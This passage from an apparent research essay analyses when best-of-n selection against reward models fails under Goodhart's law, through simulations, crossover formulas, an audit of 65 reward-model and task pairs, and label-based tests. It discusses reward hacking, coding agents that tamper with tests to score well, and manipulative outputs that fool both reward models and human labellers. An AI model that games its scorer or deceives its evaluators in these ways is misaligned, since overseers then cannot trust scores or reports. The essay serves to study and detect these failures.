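They also simulated it, using the same true values and budgets as in their tests of independent error. In six of the twelve settings, the error grew wider as quality rose, and more candidates always helped. In the other six, the worst outputs had errors about seven times as wide as those of the best. True value rose and then fell in four of these six, with peaks at 4, 6, 12 and 32 candidates as the proxy became more accurate. The largest fall was 1.94. True value averages 0 and can't exceed 1.73, so that search must have ended below the average for a random choice. The most accurate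 proxy of the four still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but true value fell by 0.60 after its peak. With the two remaining proxies, which were more accurate still, true value didn't decline within 512 candidates, but the theorem implies that it would later.

It is hard to say in general which outputs have the widest errors. Thomas and Kwa expect complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so both value and error should vary more. If the error grows in proportion to the size of the effect, good or bad, the system ends up with its worst outputs when they do more harm than its best outputs do good, but with its best outputs when the two are equal. They also note that some very good plans may be easy to evaluate, as formal proofs are. This is reassuring only if bad plans are easy to evaluate too, because it is dangerous to score good plans accurately and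 bad ones noisily.

### The crossover between correct and incorrect answers

Many tasks have only correct and incorrect answers. Yano and colleagues estimate when a search on such a task starts to go wrong. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ<sub>c</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, and those of incorrect answers normal with mean μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>w</sub>. The highest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The best incorrect answer therefore catches up with the best correct one when

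$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n},$$

which gives

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean, which makes a small search useful, and incorrect answers have the wider spread, which makes a large search harmful. With a mean gap of 1, the formula gives about 268,000 candidates for a spread gap of 0.2 and about 7 for a spread gap of 0.5.

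The crossover depends only on the ratio of the two gaps and is very sensitive to it. A ratio of 5 puts the crossover at 268,000 candidates and a ratio of 4.5 puts it at 25,000, so someone who overestimates the ratio by about a tenth overestimates the crossover about tenfold.

The formula is also only a first approximation. The next table gives the chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer when half the answers are correct, with means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers.

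| Draws n | Incorrect answers, s.d. 1.2 | Incorrect answers, s.d. 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 64% |
| 100 | 78% | 45% |
| 268,000 | 62% | under 1% |

With the smaller gap, accuracy peaks near 100 draws, thousands of times fewer than the formula gives. It then falls slowly, staying at or above the accuracy of a single draw until about 5 million draws. With the larger gap, accuracy peaks at about five draws and is below that of a single draw by 100. A developer who stops at n* may therefore have drawn too many candidates or, if the aim is only to beat a single draw, may have been able to draw more.

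Going from one draw to two and selecting the higher-scoring answer raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, and lowers it when that happens less than half the time.

Yano and colleagues looked for these patterns in mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and scored 10,000 answers for each pair with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers had the wider spread, the combination that should eventually fail. In another 11%, incorrect answers had the higher mean score.

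Accuracy over the whole collection kept rising, however. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33% at 32 draws to 39% at 8,192. Accuracy collapsed only in the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, where it fell from 16% to 5%. One reason may be that the crossover lay beyond 8,192 draws in many cases. Another is probably that a standard deviation also counts very low scores, which are never selected. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect answers spread further down than up with all six reward models. The 71% figure therefore probably overstates how often larger searches do harm, and a tester should compare the upper tails directly.

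### When dependence is harmless

Some kinds of dependence do no damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, study a true value and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

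If true value varies more than the error (a > b), the fraction is always positive. The covariance c can't be larger in size than √(ab), which is less than a, so a + c stays above zero. Stronger selection therefore keeps raising true value whatever the covariance. For example, with a = 4 and b = 1, independent error gives 0.8 units of true value per point of score. A covariance of 1 lowers this to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1.

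Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because a weaker form of Goodhart's law still applies. Among the selected outputs, the correlation between score and true value shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. The outputs are all very good, but the score becomes less and less useful for identifying the best one.

If the error varies more than true value, a higher score is no longer guaranteed to mean higher expected true value. For example, if true value has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4, and their covariance is c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected true value by 0.25.

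The result is much narrower than the conclusion in the paper's abstract, which is that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. The proof covers only joint normality, where the average error may rise or fall with true value but its spread around that average is always b − c²/a, the same for good and bad outputs. The assumption therefore excludes the counterexample of Kwa and colleagues and the theorem of Gui and colleagues, since both depend on a spread that changes. To use the favourable result, a defender has to show that the spread is constant, and nobody has shown this for a real scorer.

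Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an unfavourable case. True value is exponential with a mean of 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when true value is small. If the tail falls as 1/x², outputs that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 on average, compared with 1 for a random output. A lighter tail of 1/x³ lowers this average to about 0.000001, because an error of that size then requires an even lower true value. When the error is independent of true value, a lighter tail never makes the result worse in this way.

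### Reward models that fail after a peak

The best-known early evidence comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022. As they optimized a language model against small reward models, its true score, as judged by a larger reward model, first rose and then fell, which researchers call overoptimization.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in reward models, and they suspect that dependence between error and true value caused the fall. A policy that looks for large errors may activate features in the reward model that people dislike, so the outputs with the largest errors are also bad. They hope it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are independent of what people prefer.

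They offer this conclusion only tentatively. A stronger search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or the reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones do not. A fall in true value from a peak doesn't show that the error depends on true value, since independent heavy-tailed error can also produce one. In best-of-n sampling, an average true value below that of a single random draw would show dependence, because independent error can never cause that.

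### The audit of 65 tasks and reward models

Gui and colleagues published such results in October 2026. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. For each of the 65 pairs of model and task, they used about 500 prompts with 32 answers per prompt, which an automatic check had marked right or wrong. They then compared the share of correct answers among the four the model scored highest with the share among all 32.

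The top four were at least as good as the average in 59 pairs and worse in the other six, all of which involved MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. The table gives the budget at which each of these reward models did best and how much accuracy it had lost by 32 draws. Rank accuracy is how often the model scores a correct program above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best budget | Loss by 32 draws, percentage points |
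|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |

With the last four models, any selection did worse than taking a single draw. These are also the four with a rank accuracy below 50%, as the rule for the second draw predicts. Independent error can't explain results below random choice, so condition 2 fails for these pairs. The evidence is stronger for Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron than for the small InternLM2, whose result was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

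When Kwa and colleagues tested the reward model Starling on short texts from a chat model, its scores looked approximately normal. But someone who had approved Starling because of those light tails would have got worse programs from best-of-32 than from taking the first answer. The two tests used different kinds of text, so Starling's scores on code may be distributed differently.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs were not obviously broken. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more likely to parse without errors, and more often accompanied by explanatory text, but they contained fewer examples and checks. These differences suggest, but don't prove, that the reward models rewarded polish.

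Dependence also varied with the model that wrote the programs. With Eurus, the top four programs were 13 points better than average when a Llama model had written them and about 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. Input format can matter too. In a separate mathematics test, a reward model called Tulu did best at 64 draws when given the question and answer in the usual format. When given only the answer, presented as if a user had written it, Tulu did best at 4 draws and had lost 6 points by 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual format caused no clear decline, so the missing question alone doesn't explain the loss.

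Gui and colleagues then tried limiting the search. They used half of the prompts to decide whether each pair needed a cap and how low to set it, and measured the effect on the other half. On the six bad pairs, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points, recovering nearly all of the loss. Over all 65 pairs, the average gain was 0.85 points, because most pairs needed no cap. A softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers did about as well. Searching less, as the objection suggests, therefore worked for these failures, although for four of the six pairs it meant not searching at all.

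The quality of the top four answers predicted where a cap would help with a score of 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary rank accuracy scored 0.97, and the data can't show which is the better predictor. The dangerous scorers in this audit were poor scorers in general, so a routine accuracy test would have caught them. Such a test might not always be enough, because the simulated proxy failed despite a rank accuracy of 83%.

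The audit stopped at 32 candidates, so the 59 good pairs may fail at larger budgets. Its answers also came from 2024 models, which were much weaker than current ones at both writing code and exploiting tests.

### The objection that manipulation is not noise

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to treating the error as independent noise at all. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or inversely related to it. Smiling human faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifeless copies of people than real ones. An expert who reads a research proposal normally judges it fairly, but if the proposal were full of superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion would have no relation to its quality.

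The objection is right about independence, which is impossible for many scorers used in training. Suppose a score can't exceed 1 and some outputs are truly worth 1. Those outputs can't have a positive error, so if error were independent of true value, no output could have one, and the scorer would never overrate anything. But a program that tampers with its tests and scores 1 while being worth 0 has an error of 1, the largest possible, because it is worthless. Measured cheating rates in coding agents show that such programs are not rare.

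The equation U = V + X still holds despite this objection. The randomness in the model comes from which output the system happens to produce, and a deliberately deceptive output still has a definite score U, true value V and error X. The model can therefore represent manipulation as an error that is large on bad outputs. Because that error depends on true value, the theorems for independent error don't apply.

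Thomas and Kwa had already conceded that independence is unrealistic. In reply to a different reader, they said they had set out to study only regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. Earlier work had shown that pursuing one goal can damage another, and they found it more interesting that optimization can fail even when error and value are unrelated. They considered extremal Goodhart, where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds, more important overall, but they had not tried to model it.

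They also gave a reason for starting with independence. Some features of a plan, such as a solution to a real problem, raise its rating and make it better. Others, such as impressive vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. Treating the two groups as independent is reasonable in a simple model, but much less so for an agent with limited effort, which can spend that effort on solving the problem or on impressing the judge.

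The reply answers the objection that the model is wrong, because the model's purpose is modest. But a defender of limited search can't use the reply to justify applying the favourable theorem to a real scorer. A critic can use the unfavourable theorem more safely, because it shows that selection can become useless even when error is independent of true value.

### Testing with labelled outputs

A tester can check for dependence by labelling outputs with their true value, through hidden tests or expert review. The most direct test needs only 800 labels. For each of 400 prompts, the tester generates 100 answers, then labels the highest-scoring one and one chosen at random. This compares best-of-100 with a single draw, with a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. If the top-scoring answers are clearly worse than the random ones, the error depends on true value. If they are better,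 selection helps at that budget, though this is weak evidence about larger ones.

To see how the dependence works, the tester needs labels across the score range. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{incorrect}\mid s)} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{p_1(s)}{p_0(s)},$$

where μ is the overall share of correct answers, and p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> are the score densities of correct and incorrect answers. If 30% of answers are correct, and an incorrect answer is twice as likely as a correct one to receive some top score, then only 18% of answers with that score are correct. As Gui and colleagues point out, this formula needs no assumption about tails or independence. What matters is whether the ratio p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub> rises, levels off or falls toward the top.

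When true value has many levels, the tester can sort outputs into groups of similar value and compare the average, spread and upper tail of the error in each group. It is not enough for the error to average zero in every group, as the first counterexample shows. The spread above the average deserves the most attention, because an error that lowers a bad output's score can't cause that output to be selected.

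Mistakes in the labels can make the error look dependent on true value even when it is independent. If a label is too high, the measured true value rises and the measured error falls by the same amount. This lowers their covariance by the variance of the labelling mistakes. The tester can avoid this by getting two independent ratings of each output, then using one to calculate the error and the other to sort the outputs.

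The scores alone can't replace labels. In the audit, a measure of the top scores' spread did worse than chance at predicting where a cap would help. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule needs no labels, but it assumes that the group of scores with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. The rule reduced the damage in the cases they classed as reward hacking. With one reward model, it raised accuracy at a budget of 8,192 draws from 6% to 12%. But the assumption is wrong in the 11% of cases where incorrect answers score higher on average, and in most of those the rule never triggers.

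The tester should repeat the comparison for each kind of task and each model that writes the answers, because the sign of the effect can change from one task or model to another. The tester should also repeat it after any training on the scores.

Labels from people are also less reliable when the suspected error is manipulation. If a persuasive but worthless proposal gets the same high score from the reward model and the expert who labels it, the measured error is zero, and the test shows no dependence. Only a measure that persuasion can't affect, such as running the program on hidden inputs or waiting to see whether the proposal works, would reveal the error.
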